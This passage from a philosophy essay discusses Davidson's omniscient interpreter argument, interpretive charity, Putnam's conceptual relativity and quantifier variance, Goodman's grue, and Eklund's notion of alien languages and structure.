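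### From a possible interpreter to actual beliefs

Nobody has shown that an omniscient interpreter exists, and Foley and Fumerton (1985) argued in *Davidson's theism* that this is a problem for Davidson. As Reynolds reports their objection, Davidson relies on the claim that such a being would find most of Jones's beliefs true if it existed, but a world that contained one might be very different from ours. For example, Jones might be the victim of a cruel deception that an all-knowing being would have stopped. The being would then find Jones mostly right in its world, but this wouldn't show that he is mostly right in ours.

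Reynolds restates the argument without the conditional. The new version starts with any world in which Jones has beliefs. A second world copies every fact about the first, except facts about what people think and mean, and adds only an omniscient interpreter who interferes with nothing. If a machine is deceiving Jones in the first world, the same machine is at work in the second. The interpreter discovers Jones's beliefs there, agrees with most of them and is never wrong, so most of them are true. Since what Jones believes depends on facts that are the same in both worlds, most of his beliefs must be true in the first world too.

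Adding an interpreter might change what people believe. Byrne imagines a believer with such sharp senses that he would notice anyone trying to interpret him, and who correctly believes that nobody is doing so. Reynolds could answer that the interpreter might interpret the believer long after his death. Anthony Brueckner, whom Edward (2026) quotes in *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism*, puts the interpreter in a different possible world, with perfect knowledge of ours. Goldberg (2003) discusses the related charge that the argument shows only that most beliefs are *possibly* true, which the sceptic can accept. Reynolds's version seems to avoid this charge, because it applies to every world that contains a believer, including the actual one.

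Bruce Vermazen had objected that Davidson's own views rule out an omniscient interpreter. If rival translations of a speaker can be equally good, there is no single fact about exactly what anyone believes, yet the omniscient interpreter definitely believes every truth about the world outside people's minds. Reynolds replies by imagining two omniscient interpreters who interpret each other. One may be unable to tell whether a sentence of the other's is about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. But each knows that the other has every true belief about both, so the choice of translation doesn't affect which beliefs it ascribes to the other.

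### An interpreter who is always wrong

A sceptic can also use the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, describes an "omni-ignorant" interpreter, whose beliefs are all false. Like the all-knowing interpreter, this being would rely on its own beliefs and so find that people mostly agreed with it, which would mean that most human beliefs are false. Kirk Ludwig pointed out that we could rule this being out only if we already had an argument that we can't be massively mistaken.

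Thorpe accepts that this defeats the argument as most readers understand it, but he thinks Davidson never needed an omniscient interpreter. An interpreter has to explain why people act and speak as they do in their actual surroundings. Suppose a Portuguese speaker says "lá se vai um gato" whenever a cat goes by. An interpreter who mistakes the cats for teapots is wrong about what prompts the sentence, so the translation fails however much agreement it produces. Thorpe compares this interpreter to someone who tries to explain yesterday's events while holding false beliefs about what happened. Correct interpretation therefore requires true beliefs about the speaker's surroundings, and a speaker who largely agrees with a correct interpreter has largely true beliefs too.

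He adds that if agreement were enough, two contradictory interpretations could both be correct. The omniscient interpreter would conclude that a woman believes she has hands, and the omni-ignorant one would conclude that she doesn't.

Thorpe seems right that the omni-ignorant interpreter would fail. But his defence depends heavily on the claim that a simple belief is about whatever typically causes it. Crane and Svoboda (2004), in *Causation, Interpretation and Omniscience*, argue that the omniscient interpreter argument conflicts with that claim, and that Davidson should give up the claim if he wants to keep his theory of the mind. Without it, Thorpe would have no obvious way to infer true belief from correct interpretation.

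Davidson retracted the omniscient interpreter argument twenty-two years after publishing it, according to Silcox's *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2007). Thorpe cites a report that Davidson said in conversation that he wished he had never mentioned the omniscient interpreter.

Silcox thinks that people have underestimated the argument. He thinks it looks implausible because Davidson suggests that an omniscient being would use the same methods as a fallible human. Silcox proposes to solve this problem with a theory on which "belief" is ambiguous. A familiar ambiguity suggests how that might help. In one sense, Priestley believed that a mouse lives longer in oxygen than in ordinary air, because the gas he believed this about was oxygen. But he had no concept of oxygen, so in another sense he didn't believe it. An omniscient interpreter could report beliefs in the first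 sense, using its own concepts for the things they are about. It could then agree with Priestley about the gas without sharing his way of thinking about it, but we couldn't learn from its verdict whether that way of thinking was correct.

### A brain that has always lived in a vat

Suppose Vera is a brain that has floated in a vat since before birth. A computer sends her the nerve signals she would get from a body in an ordinary town, and adjusts them to whatever she tries to do. When the computer is in a certain state, T, Vera seems to see a tree and thinks "There is a tree". The sceptic says she is wrong, since there is no tree in the vat. An interpreter who follows Davidson looks for the typical cause of her thought, finds T, and takes the thought to be true whenever the computer is in T, and so judges that she is right.

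She can still make mistakes. If the computer is simulating a painted stage set and she thinks "There is a tree", the interpreter will say that she is wrong, and she will agree once she gets closer. Thorpe accepts this picture and says that Davidson's argument allows that someone could be a brain in a vat, but not one with mostly false beliefs. Such a brain might also have no beliefs at all.

Reynolds defends a similar verdict about people whom aliens have raised in empty space. Machines supply light to their eyes and food to their throats, so that from the skin inwards they are exactly like people on Earth. One woman seems to be getting into a car, but there is nothing around her for thousands of miles. She has the same experiences and brain states as a driver on Earth, and several theories imply that she is deluded. Colin McGinn would also consider the shape of her movements and what they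 evolved to do, so that someone who walks in a square probably believes that a square object is in the way.

Reynolds challenges the appeal to experience by imagining that he spends five minutes in the machine after a warning. He would seem to feel rain on a city street, but he wouldn't believe it was raining. This is good evidence that experiences alone don't determine beliefs, but weaker evidence about the woman, who has had no warning and has no earlier life to compare with her present one.

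Reynolds also points out that her beliefs are useful. If she doesn't "step out of the way" of a car, the machines will injure her, and a full technical description of the machines would be far too long to act on. He admits that a useful belief can still be false, so he asks what she would say if someone told her the truth. She would have to keep talking about cars and dinner, as the philosopher George Berkeley kept talking about his coach after deciding that matter didn't exist. Berkeley thought that some people were wrong about what coaches are but still right about whether one was coming. Reynolds thinks she should say the same about her companions.

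Vera has never come across a tree or talked to anyone who has, so nothing seems to connect her word "tree" with trees. This weakens the objection that Davidson's interpreter has changed the subject of her beliefs from trees to a computer rather than vindicated them. The objection is much stronger for a woman whom kidnappers put in a vat last night. She has used "tree" for trees all her life, so if she thinks this morning that there is one outside her window, she is wrong. If she stays in the vat for forty years, it becomes much less clear what she is talking about.

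The interpreter can't find even all of Vera's beliefs true. Her belief that there are two trees in the garden might be true of two parts of the simulation, but her belief that her sister is fond of her is false if her sister is software that feels nothing, whatever the word "sister" refers to. Reynolds avoids this problem by letting his people in space talk to one another. Hurtado remarks that the sceptic accuses us of being mistaken, not of being ignorant. Vera isn't mistaken about the trees, but she has no idea what they are, and most people who worry about being in a vat would not be much happier to learn that they were in her position.

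### Truth, humanity or knowledge

Under the principle of charity, an interpreter prefers readings on which the speaker is mostly right. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity instead, under which the interpreter ascribes the beliefs one would have in the speaker's place, true or false. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. Paul can see a man with a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man isn't a philosopher. The only man at the party drinking a martini is out of sight, and he is a philosopher. An interpreter who just maximised truth would take Paul to be talking about the man he can't see. An interpreter following the principle of humanity would conclude that Paul is talking about the man in front of him and has made an understandable mistake.

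Timothy Williamson has proposed a third rule, that interpreters should choose the interpretation on which the speaker knows the most. It gives the same result as Grandy's rule in Paul's case, because Paul could know a lot about the man in front of him but nothing about the one out of sight. Siantonas (2023) develops this idea into a theory based on what people are best disposed to know.

The three rules seem to give different verdicts on an eighteenth-century chemist who says "Phlogiston leaves burning wood".

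| Rule | What the chemist's sentence means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Chemical energy leaves burning wood. | True, but he didn't know it |
| Humanity | A substance present in everything that burns leaves burning wood. | False, but reasonable |
| Knowledge | Burning wood loses what made it able to burn. | True, and he knew it |

A charitable interpreter of "phlogiston" looks for something that really leaves burning wood. Smoke and steam do, but the phlogiston chemist says phlogiston also leaves burning metals, which get heavier as they burn. Energy fits both cases better, and in 1871 the chemist William Odling suggested that believers in phlogiston had been describing energy.

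To apply the principle of humanity, we imagine ourselves in the chemist's laboratory. We watch a log burn and weigh the small amount of ash that remains, with no theory of oxygen or energy. We would probably think a substance had escaped from the wood. No single substance escapes from everything that burns, so the belief is false.

If we maximise knowledge, the chemist gets little from the energy reading, because he had no evidence about energy as later chemists understood it. But he had excellent evidence that wood burns and its ash doesn't, and this counts as knowledge under the reading in the last row of the table. A defender of Williamson might object that this reading leaves the chemist's claims with too little content. They could say instead that "phlogiston" refers to nothing, and that the chemist knew plenty about wood and ash that he could have expressed without the word. Williamson's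 rule doesn't clearly settle which of these two interpretations is better.

The principle of humanity seems to give the best account of what the phlogiston chemist believed. When Antoine Lavoisier denied that phlogiston existed, both sides thought they disagreed about whether a particular substance was real. If "phlogiston" meant chemical energy, Lavoisier was wrong, and if it meant whatever lets wood burn, he was denying something obvious. But someone deciding whether to take the phlogiston chemist's advice about fuel would learn more by asking what he knew than what he believed.

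Davidson could replace the principle of charity with the principle of humanity without giving up much. All three rules imply that the chemist was right when he said that the wood was burning or that some ash was left. Reynolds notes that Davidson's case for agreement starts from the causes of simple beliefs like these and doesn't depend on charity.

The principle of humanity is less helpful with Vera. To apply it, we would have to know what we would believe if we had been in a vat since before birth, and that is the very thing in dispute. The rule of maximising knowledge gives a clearer answer. Vera could know a great deal about the states of the computer, which she has dealt with all her life, but nothing about trees, so the rule favours the interpreter who takes her to be thinking about the computer.

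## When two descriptions count the same things differently

Two people can agree about everything they can see and still count different numbers of things. Hilary Putnam thought that in some of these cases, no fact makes only one of the counts correct. He called this conceptual relativity.

### Three objects or seven

Putnam (1990), in *Realism with a Human Face*, describes a world that contains three individuals, a, b and c. He credits such examples to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, with whom he worked on inductive logic in the early 1950s. Carnap counts three objects. But some Polish logicians, following Stanisław Leśniewski, believe that any two objects have a sum, which is a further object with both of them as parts. A logician of this kind counts seven:

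a, b, c, a + b, a + c, b + c, a + b + c

To form an object, she can include or leave out each of the three individuals, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. One of these is empty, so 7 remain. In general, if Carnap counts n objects, she counts 2ⁿ − 1.

The parts of a sum needn't touch or have anything to do with each other. Putnam invents an opponent of sums, Professor Antipode, who says it is "just plain crazy" to believe in an object made of the Eiffel Tower and his nose.

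### Translating in each direction

The logician can easily translate what Carnap says into her own language by reading "object" as "object without parts". "There are exactly three objects" becomes "There are exactly three objects without parts", and she agrees.

Translating back is harder. Suppose a is red, and b and c are black. The logician says, "There is an object that is partly red and partly black", and gives a + b as an example. Carnap recognizes no such object. Putnam suggests that he translate her sentence as "There is a red object and there is a black object". This always gives the right result, because a sum can be partly red only if it contains a red individual, and partly black only if it contains a black one. But nothing in Carnap's sentence corresponds to the phrase "an object that is partly red and partly black", so he has to translate the sentence as a whole.

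He can do this by talking about several individuals together whenever she talks about a sum. For example, her "There are exactly seven objects" becomes his "There are exactly seven ways to choose one or more objects", which is true if there are three individuals.

The method might not work in every world. Rossberg (2008), in *On the Logic of Quantifier Variance*, considers "gunk", matter in which every part has smaller parts. A world of gunk contains no individuals without parts, so Carnap would have nothing to start from. Rossberg doubts that ordinary English has any equivalent for some claims about sums of infinitely many pieces of gunk.

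In the world of three individuals, though, Carnap can check, without using the logician's concept of a sum, everything she says about how many objects there are and what colours they have. This is a problem for premise 2 of the sceptical argument in the same way as the Martian's ability to detect lightning without the human concept of it.

### How the translation changes the verdict

Suppose the logician is the assessor and Carnap makes four claims about a, b and c, the last two of them after miscounting.

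| Carnap's claim | Taken word for word | With "object" as "object without parts" |
|---|---|---|
| There are exactly three objects. | False | True |
| No object is partly red and partly black. | False | True |
| There are exactly four objects. | False | False |
| There are exactly seven objects. | True | False |

If she translates his words literally, she will judge him wrong when he has counted correctly, and right when he has counted four objects too many. The principle of charity favours the second translation because it makes most of his careful claims true and still lets her notice his mistakes.

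Word-for-word translation also causes trouble with claims about what is possible. Carnap might say that there could have been exactly two objects. Rossberg points out that the logician would have to call this impossible, since 2ⁿ − 1 is never 2 when n is a whole number. The logician can avoid this by taking Carnap to mean two atoms (objects without parts).

In most human speech, "thing" doesn't mean "object without parts". If the host says there are two things on the table, she means the tomatoes, which have skins and seeds. Hirsch and Warren note in *Quantifier Variance* that ordinary English speakers reject the distinctive claims of both those who believe in every sum and those who believe only in things without parts. Ordinary speakers believe in trout and turkeys, but not in "trout-turkeys". An assessor would have to learn which collections of matter humans usually treat as single things.

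*Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics* (Marvan 2016) discusses a lamp with a detachable shade. The base and bulb make a lamp without the shade, and so do the base, bulb and shade. If the logician counts both, she seems to find two lamps where anyone else would find one. Marvan treats her count as a claim that observation can disprove. The logician could answer that shopkeepers count only lamps that aren't parts of other lamps, and agree that there is one lamp for sale.

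Professor Antipode is harder to interpret charitably. If he says "There is no object made of a and b", the logician could take him to mean that no object without parts has a and b as parts. That is true, but too obvious to be what excites him. He has heard her theory and thinks it is false, just as Lavoisier thought the phlogiston theory was false.

### Is one count correct?

Putnam denies that any fact decides between the two ways of counting. A realist might say that there is one world, like a piece of dough, which people can cut up in different ways. Putnam asks what the parts of the dough are. If the realist lists all seven objects, he has just given the logician's description. Putnam lists several views of how "There is an object that is partly red and partly black" relates to "There is a red object and there is a black object". The two sentences might have the same meaning, they might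 merely be true together, or the first might be false but a useful fiction. He thinks no fact decides between these views either.

Eli Hirsch developed Putnam's idea into a theory called quantifier variance, where quantifiers are expressions like "there is" and "all". Hirsch and Warren argue that "there is" could have different meanings in different languages and still obey the same basic rules of logic. If the logician consistently uses "there is" to count sums as objects, charity requires us to interpret her so that "There are seven objects" is true. Carnap's "There are three objects" is also true in his language. The dispute is then merely verbal, like an argument about football between an American and an Englishman who mean different games.

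Hirsch and Warren need a way to stop this from turning every stubborn disagreement into a verbal one. They call two languages equivalent if every sentence of either has a counterpart in the other that would be true in the same circumstances. They say that neither language describes reality better only if the two are equivalent. Someone who believes that there is life on Mars and someone who denies it can't both be right in this way, because a soil sample could settle the matter.

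They also deny that their theory makes objects depend on people. Humans invented the concept of a planet, but they didn't invent the planets.

Putnam would reject part of this account. Marvan explains that Putnam didn't think "object" has two separate dictionary meanings. Putnam compared it to "coffee" in "There is too much coffee on the table", which someone might say about full mugs, a spill or bags of beans. The word keeps its core meaning, but people use it differently on each occasion. Whether or not Putnam is right, an assessor has to find out how the speaker is using the word.

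Peter van Inwagen finds Putnam's argument unintelligible. He thinks that "exists" has only one meaning, which he connects with counting. On his view, to say that unicorns don't exist is to say that the number of unicorns is zero, and number words mean the same whatever we count. According to Marvan, he denies that a cat and a dog have a sum, and thinks we could no more create sums by convention than we could create a golden mountain. But Hirsch never claims that a convention creates anything. In arguing from number words, van Inwagen also seems to assume what is in dispute. "There are exactly two objects" means that there is an object, that there is another, and that there is nothing else, so if "there is" can vary in meaning, "exactly two" can too.

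Raatikainen (2001), in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*, objects that Putnam confuses choosing a language with accepting a theory. Antipode could learn to use "part" exactly as the logician's grammar allows and still deny her postulate that any two objects have a sum. Adding a word to a language doesn't add objects to the world. Raatikainen is right that they can share a vocabulary, but this doesn't show that they mean the same thing by it. Hirsch would look at how they use whole sentences. If they would accept the same observations, expect the same events, and never give up their views about sums, it is hard to see what else would show that they disagree about more than words.

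### Whether reality has a preferred language

Theodore Sider thinks one side could be right because its language matches the structure of reality better, even if speakers of the other language say nothing false. In *Ontological Realism* (2009), he says that questions about which composite objects exist are as substantive as the question of whether there are extraterrestrials.

In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), Sider imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a boundary down the middle and blue on the other. Some people ignore this boundary and draw a diagonal one, calling everything on one side of it "bred" and everything on the other side "rue". Their statements are true, but they seem to have missed something important about their universe.

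Sider applies the same idea to "there is". If one possible meaning matches reality's structure best, metaphysicians can agree to use it and ask whether sums exist in that sense. Their question wouldn't be just about words, even if ordinary English uses another meaning. He argues that one meaning probably does match best because our most successful theories all use quantifiers.

This argument gives some support to the idea that reality has the kind of structure quantifiers describe, but it doesn't support either count of a, b and c. Carnap and the logician both use quantifiers, and no observation would favour one count over the other. Sider could say that simpler theories are more likely to match the structure of reality. But Carnap counts fewer objects, while the logician has a neater rule for when objects form another object, and it is unclear which kind of simplicity matters more.

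Marvan thinks physics provides better examples than sums. Physicists divide particles into fermions, such as neutrons, and bosons, such as photons. Two fermions can't be in the same quantum state, but any number of bosons can. Yet in some models, physicists can convert a description that uses only fermions into one that uses only bosons, and both fit the same observations. Neither description looks like an optional extra, as sums may. But the conversion works only in models with a particular number of dimensions, so it doesn't show that there is never a fact about which kind of particle a system contains.

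### Davidson's objection

Davidson would deny that Carnap and the logician have different conceptual schemes, because we have just translated between their languages. They also share a great deal, because everything on the logician's list is made up of a, b and c.

In "Truth and Convention", a chapter of the same book, Putnam answers that these aren't translations in Davidson's sense. No ordinary translator would say that "There is an object that is partly red and partly black" *means* "There is a red object and there is a black object". If Carnap could understand a foreign sentence only by using an ordinary translation to state its truth condition in his own language, he would have to conclude that the logician's sentence was meaningless, even though he knows exactly when she would use it. Putnam thinks Davidson wrongly assumes that each interpreter has a single home language, when someone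 could be at home in both ways of counting.

Davidson could reply that such a person has one larger language, just as English grew when its speakers learned the word "phlogiston". But combining the two ways of counting is riskier than adding a noun. Rossberg uses a proof by J. H. Harris to show why. Suppose that Carnap adds the logician's "there is" to his own language as a second phrase, "there is*", and that both phrases obey the usual rules of logic for any name:

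1. There is* something partly red and partly black.
2. Suppose that Patch is such a thing.
3. Then, by the rule for Carnap's own phrase, there is something partly red and partly black.

The third line no longer depends on anything about Patch in particular, so it follows from the first. But Carnap denies the third line. Rossberg concludes that quantifier variance contradicts itself.

Hirsch and Warren answer that Carnap can say that the logician's sentence is true in her language without asserting it in his own. If a foreign language used "dogs" for sharks, "Dogs live in the water" would be true in that language, but we wouldn't have to believe that dogs live in the water. This seems to be enough for an assessor, who only has to report whether the logician is right. Putnam's bilingual interpreter must also avoid using names from one way of counting to draw conclusions in the other.

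Thompson (1991), in *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content?*, sides with Davidson. He points out that Putnam also accepts the principle of charity, and argues that this commits Putnam to a single scheme shared by all persons. If so, "scheme" is a misleading word for the difference between Carnap and the logician, though that difference could still lead an assessor to the wrong verdict.

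### Categories that are bad for prediction

A way of counting can produce only true statements and still lead to bad predictions. Suppose that a, b and c are marbles in a bag, each counted as an object without parts, and that only a is red, as before. The logician truly says that most objects in the bag are at least partly red, since a, a + b, a + c and a + b + c make four out of seven. If she bets on the next draw as if the marble had a 4/7 chance of being red, she should expect to lose money, because the chance is 1/3. Her statement would still be true if the bag held a thousand marbles and only one were red. To bet sensibly, she has to count only individual marbles, because those are what people draw from the bag.

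She could discover this mistake by watching a few dozen draws. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman described a category whose effect on predictions might not show up for a very long time. With a cutoff at the start of 2050, something is *grue* if it is green and someone first examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Grue emeralds don't change colour when 2050 begins. One that a jeweller examined in 2020 stays grue for as long as it stays green.

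Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Suppose a being sorts things into grue and not grue, as humans sort them into green and not green. It accepts every observation of emeralds that we accept. But when it reasons that new emeralds will be like the others, it expects an emerald first dug up in 2050 to be grue, and therefore blue, while we expect it to be green.

Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the category artificial, because whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. He used a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue and first examined before 2050, or green and not examined before then. The being, which starts with "grue" and "bleen", can define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so for it, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date.

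Critics have looked for a difference in how people apply "green" and "grue". A human can see that an emerald is green without knowing when it was first examined, but a being with eyes like ours would need to know that before calling it grue. This is a good reason for creatures like us to find "green" simpler. But a being whose senses worked differently might find "grue" just as simple, and the objection gives no reason to expect the world to suit our senses rather than that being's.

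Past success doesn't help us choose between green and grue either, since every prediction that an emerald would be grue has been right so far. For the same reason, natural selection can't yet have favoured people who think in green over beings that think in grue.

Goodman's own solution was to rely on categories that people have often used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. Humans have used "green" in predictions for thousands of years and "grue" hardly ever. But a community of grue-thinkers would have the opposite history, so Goodman's rule would seem to justify their prediction as well as ours. Sider could say instead that green matches a real similarity between things and grue doesn't, in which case the grue-thinkers reason badly whatever their history. The grue case gives his idea of structure more support than the dispute about sums did, because structure would explain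 why some true generalisations are a good guide to new cases. But it doesn't show that one meaning of "there is" has the same advantage.

Whichever account of justification is correct, the two predictions can't both be true, because the emerald dug up in 2050 can't be both green all over and blue all over. If it is green, the being will have to admit that the human prediction was true. It might still call the prediction a lucky guess, as we would if someone had correctly predicted blue. It could agree with us about the colour of every emerald ever examined and still think that we had no good reason for our prediction.

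### Why not "true for them"?

If a human says that there are exactly three objects, then under conceptual relativity an assessor can answer "Yes, if you don't count sums", or can say that the count is true but uses a way of sorting things that the assessor finds pointless. The assessor never has to say that the claim is "true for them", which suggests that the same claim is true for humans and false for someone else. Once the logician knows what Carnap is counting, she doesn't think his claim is false, and she can say that it is true without adding "for Carnap".

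Putnam insists that once we say what we mean by "object", the number of objects is not a matter of convention. If everyone in Carnap's country believed that the world of a, b and c contained four objects, they would be wrong by their own way of counting.

Conceptual relativity also applies only where each description can be translated into the other. People once believed that bad air from marshes caused malaria, but doctors now know that mosquitoes spread the parasite that causes it. Both beliefs would lead people to expect less malaria after they drained a marsh, but only the second would lead them to expect less among people who sleep under bed nets, which let air through and keep mosquitoes out. People who sleep under nets do catch malaria less often, and no translation that preserved what people meant by "air" could make both accounts true.

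## Languages and logics built unlike any human one

Carnap and the logician count differently, but both name things and describe them. The philosopher Matti Eklund imagines people who do neither, in a story that opens his book *Alien Structure* (2024) and that he retells in *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024). An explorer returns from a distant planet much like Earth. The people there find their way around as well as we do, and their science and technology are successful. But their words aren't nouns, verbs or adjectives, and nobody can restate what they say with names, quantifiers and predicates (expressions like "is wise").

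The explorer lived among these people until she learned their language, and she taught some of them hers. They learned when to say which human sentences. Yet they found it incredible that reality could contain objects that have properties and stand in relations to each other, as it must for those sentences to be true.

Davidson would doubt that anyone could recognise a language they couldn't translate. But Eklund's claim is about kinds of words, and he allows that a human sentence might be true in the same circumstances as an alien one.

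### What makes a language alien

Eklund, in *Varieties of Alienness*, calls one language alien relative to another if it has kinds of meaningful expression, or ways of combining them, that the other lacks. Suppose one language has only simple sentences, like "It is raining", and a second also has "and", "or" and "not". The second is alien relative to the first. Adding new simple sentences to the first would not give it anything that works like "not".

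A language is alien without qualification if it is alien relative to every familiar language. Familiar languages include at least the natural languages of the West and the standard languages of logic. The explorer's hosts speak a *thoroughly* alien language, because they build their sentences from alien expressions instead of familiar ones.

Missing vocabulary doesn't make a language alien. English once had no word for phlogiston, but it had nouns, so the word could be added as one. Even "grue" is an ordinary predicate, as Eklund points out in *AI and Alien Languages*.

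Unfamiliar grammar isn't enough either. Jorge Luis Borges's story "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius" describes a language with no nouns. It has no word for the moon, only a verb meaning "to moon", so its speakers report a moonrise over a river by saying "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". Eklund replies in *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* that verbs are a kind of word we already know.

Peter Sullivan suggested a more promising example, a language whose sentences consist entirely of words of one type. But word order could easily serve as a verb in such a language, so that "Socrates Plato" means that Socrates taught Plato. Eklund calls this kind of suspicion the disguise objection. A supposedly alien sentence looks like a disguised English one if someone explains it in English, but if they explain it only in the alien language, we may wonder whether it means anything.

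The objection makes it hard to give a convincing example, but it doesn't show that alien languages are impossible. Eklund's main argument is that it would be "something of a miracle" if familiar languages already contained every possible kind of expression. This is a good reason to think some language could have an element that ours lack. But as he admits, it doesn't show that a language could do without familiar elements altogether, like the one the explorer reports.

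Strange grammar may hide familiar meanings, but Mahant (2025), in *Alien Structure*, a review of the book, raises the reverse difficulty. Visitors could speak what sounds like perfect English and mean something alien by it, as some philosophers have suggested AI systems might.

A language might even have units that go beyond sentences. The linguist Andrew Carstairs-McCarthy imagines a Martian who learns that noun phrases refer to things and combine with verb phrases to make sentences, which are true or false. The Martian assumes that sentences must combine with another kind of unit to make larger ones that relate to the world in a third way, and so on without end. An Earthling replies that humans stop at sentences. Eklund's nearest human example of a larger unit is an argument, which consists of sentences and can be sound or unsound. But people use arguments to establish that sentences are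 true, so arguments don't really go beyond sentences. If the Martian's language has units that do, asking whether they are true would be like asking whether the noun phrase "the two tomatoes" is true.

### Describing a structure and presenting it

Eklund argues that a familiar language can *describe* an alien structure without *presenting* it, so our discussing alien languages in English does not show that English can express whatever they can. "Their words refer to something other than objects" describes such a structure. To present it, a language would need sentences that represent it truly or, on a more demanding reading, perspicuously, which means that their logical form corresponds in the right way to the part of reality they represent.

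Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, explains this with two sentences that Eklund takes from Agustín Rayo:

- There are no dinosaurs.
- The number of dinosaurs is zero.

The same facts plausibly make both "There are no dinosaurs" and "The number of dinosaurs is zero" true. But the second sentence gives the impression that there is an object, the number zero, as well as a lack of dinosaurs. If numbers aren't objects, the first sentence is more perspicuous, meaning that its structure better matches the structure of the facts. Similarly, "Socrates is wise" fits a fact with two constituents (Socrates and wisdom), while "Socrates instantiates wisdom" fits a fact with three (Socrates, instantiation and wisdom).

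An alien structure is one that only an alien language could properly present, if any language could. Sider similarly thinks that some languages match reality better than others, but he expects the best one to use quantifiers, as ours do.

Eklund himself sees a problem with perspicuity. "This emerald is grue" seems to match the fact that the emerald is grue just as well as "This emerald is green" matches the fact that it is green. If every simple truth has its own matching fact, nearly all of them will be perspicuous. He doesn't think this defeats the idea, but it means that anyone who uses it must say which facts reality contains.

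### Piggybacking on a foreign word

Suppose that the explorer's hosts use the word "flurg", and that we introduce a word of our own:

Let F refer to whatever they refer to by "flurg", if it refers to anything.

People introduce words like this all the time. A detective can call whoever robbed the grocery yesterday "Pete the Robber" and then talk about Pete without knowing who he is. If F works the same way, English can now refer to what "flurg" refers to. This is the piggybacking strategy, and it threatens the claim that there are things familiar languages cannot refer to.

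Eklund objects that F may refer to the same thing as "flurg" but doesn't represent it in the same way. Suppose we let the letter "A" mean that Socrates is wise. "A" can then be true, but it doesn't show that the fact involves a man and a property. Similarly, F would not show the structure of what it stands for.

Richardson replies that "A" can show as much as the sentence does. We could let the crossbar stand for Socrates and the inverted V for being wise, and let joining them mean that he is wise. The letter's shape allows this, but we hadn't thought of the letter as having parts.

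The general idea is a structure-preserving map, which mathematicians call a homomorphism. Suppose that ∗ is a way of combining things in one system and • is a way of combining things in another. A map h from the first system to the second preserves structure if, for any a and b in the first,

h(a ∗ b) = h(a) • h(b)

A translation preserves a way of combining things if translating the combination gives the same result as combining the translations. For example, doubling preserves addition, because 2 × (3 + 4) and (2 × 3) + (2 × 4) are both 14. Squaring doesn't, because (3 + 4)² is 49 but 3² + 4² is 25.

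We can extend Richardson's letter into a small language with four parts.

| Part of a sign | Translation |
|---|---|
| Crossbar | Socrates |
| Dot | Plato |
| Inverted V | is wise |
| Circle | is old |

Each sign is a crossbar or a dot inside an inverted V or a circle. The outer shape stands for a name and the mark inside it for a predicate, whereas an English sentence puts the name before the predicate. A crossbar in an inverted V means "Socrates is wise", and a dot in a circle means "Plato is old". Anyone who knows what the shapes and marks stand for can also read a dot in an inverted V as "Socrates is old", even if they have never seen that sign before.

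But if we swap "Socrates" and "Plato" in the table, the map still preserves structure, and the letter "A" means that Plato is wise. So preserving structure isn't enough to determine what the parts refer to. Richardson relies on the original stipulation for that.

A bigger problem is that nobody can write such a table for "flurg". Richardson concedes this, because writing one would require him to state the alien structure in his own terms. Instead, he makes a second stipulation, that F has a logical form that preserves whatever makes the alien word perspicuous. He accepts that this may be hard or even impossible in practice, but sees nothing that makes it impossible in principle.

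This stipulation seems too easy. A student who writes "Let Q be the shortest proof of this theorem" has a name for the proof but none of its steps. If the stipulation did succeed, English would gain a new kind of expression, and by Eklund's definition, English with F would be alien relative to present English. Richardson tries to avoid this by having F copy only the features that matter for perspicuity, but if those are the features that make "flurg" alien, F is alien too. As with "phlogiston", it matters whether we are asking about English today or English as it might become. Eklund has no trouble with the second, since he thinks humans might be able to learn an alien language.

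### Direct and indirect understanding

Richardson thinks the real difference between us and the aliens is a kind of understanding. On one theory, someone who hears and understands "The cat is on the mat" just has the thought that the cat is on the mat, or even believes it. Richardson calls this direct understanding. On a rival theory, the person knows, believes or perceives that the sentence *means* that the cat is on the mat. This is indirect understanding. He suggests that each theory may be right about a different kind of understanding.

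He then proposes his own definition. A language is alien if directly understanding all of it takes mental resources that people don't use to understand familiar languages directly, or don't use in the same way. His example is a language that people can understand directly only by forming mental images. If people can understand familiar languages without mental images, this language is alien, even though many humans could learn it. People who report having no mental images could at best understand it indirectly, and the same would be true of all humans if an alien language required an ability that no human has.

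This account explains what seems to be missing when we use F. We can say "F" at the right moments and know that it stands for whatever "flurg" stands for, but we don't have the thought an alien has on hearing it. Eklund makes a similar comparison with someone who parrots questions without having the concept of a question.

Richardson may be too generous about indirect understanding. He compares our grasp of the alien word to knowing what "water" means without knowing about hydrogen and oxygen, but people who know no chemistry can still recognise and use water. Someone who knows only that the Finnish word "kissa" refers to whatever Finns call "kissa" can't recognise one. The explorer is much better off because she knows when her hosts would say each sentence. So how much an outsider can judge depends on what else they know about the word, and the stipulation adds very little.

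### Could the aliens judge "Socrates is wise"?

One of the explorer's pupils could in turn introduce a sentence G to mean whatever humans mean by "Socrates is wise". The pupil would then know that G is true if and only if the human sentence is, but not whether either is true.

To find out whether "Socrates is wise" is a good sentence to use, the alien pupil would need a human it could trust or some way of checking for itself. Its language lessons would help it check, because it might have noticed that humans call people wise when their advice usually turns out well and they see what others have overlooked. The aliens cope with their surroundings as successfully as we do, so their language presumably has ways of keeping track of such things. The pupil could follow Socrates around Athens for a month and conclude that the sentence was a good one to use. It might even correct an Athenian who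 mistook a confident fraud for a wise man.

The pupil could also learn how our sentences are related. It could know that "Socrates is wise" shares one part with "Socrates is old" and another with "Plato is wise". It could learn that anyone who accepts the first two should also accept "Someone is both wise and old". With a table like the one for the letter "A", it could work out when to use sentences it had never heard.

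It would miss the thought a human has on hearing the sentence, if that thought requires thinking of an object as having a property. It could follow the rule about "someone" because the rule had always worked, but it wouldn't see why.

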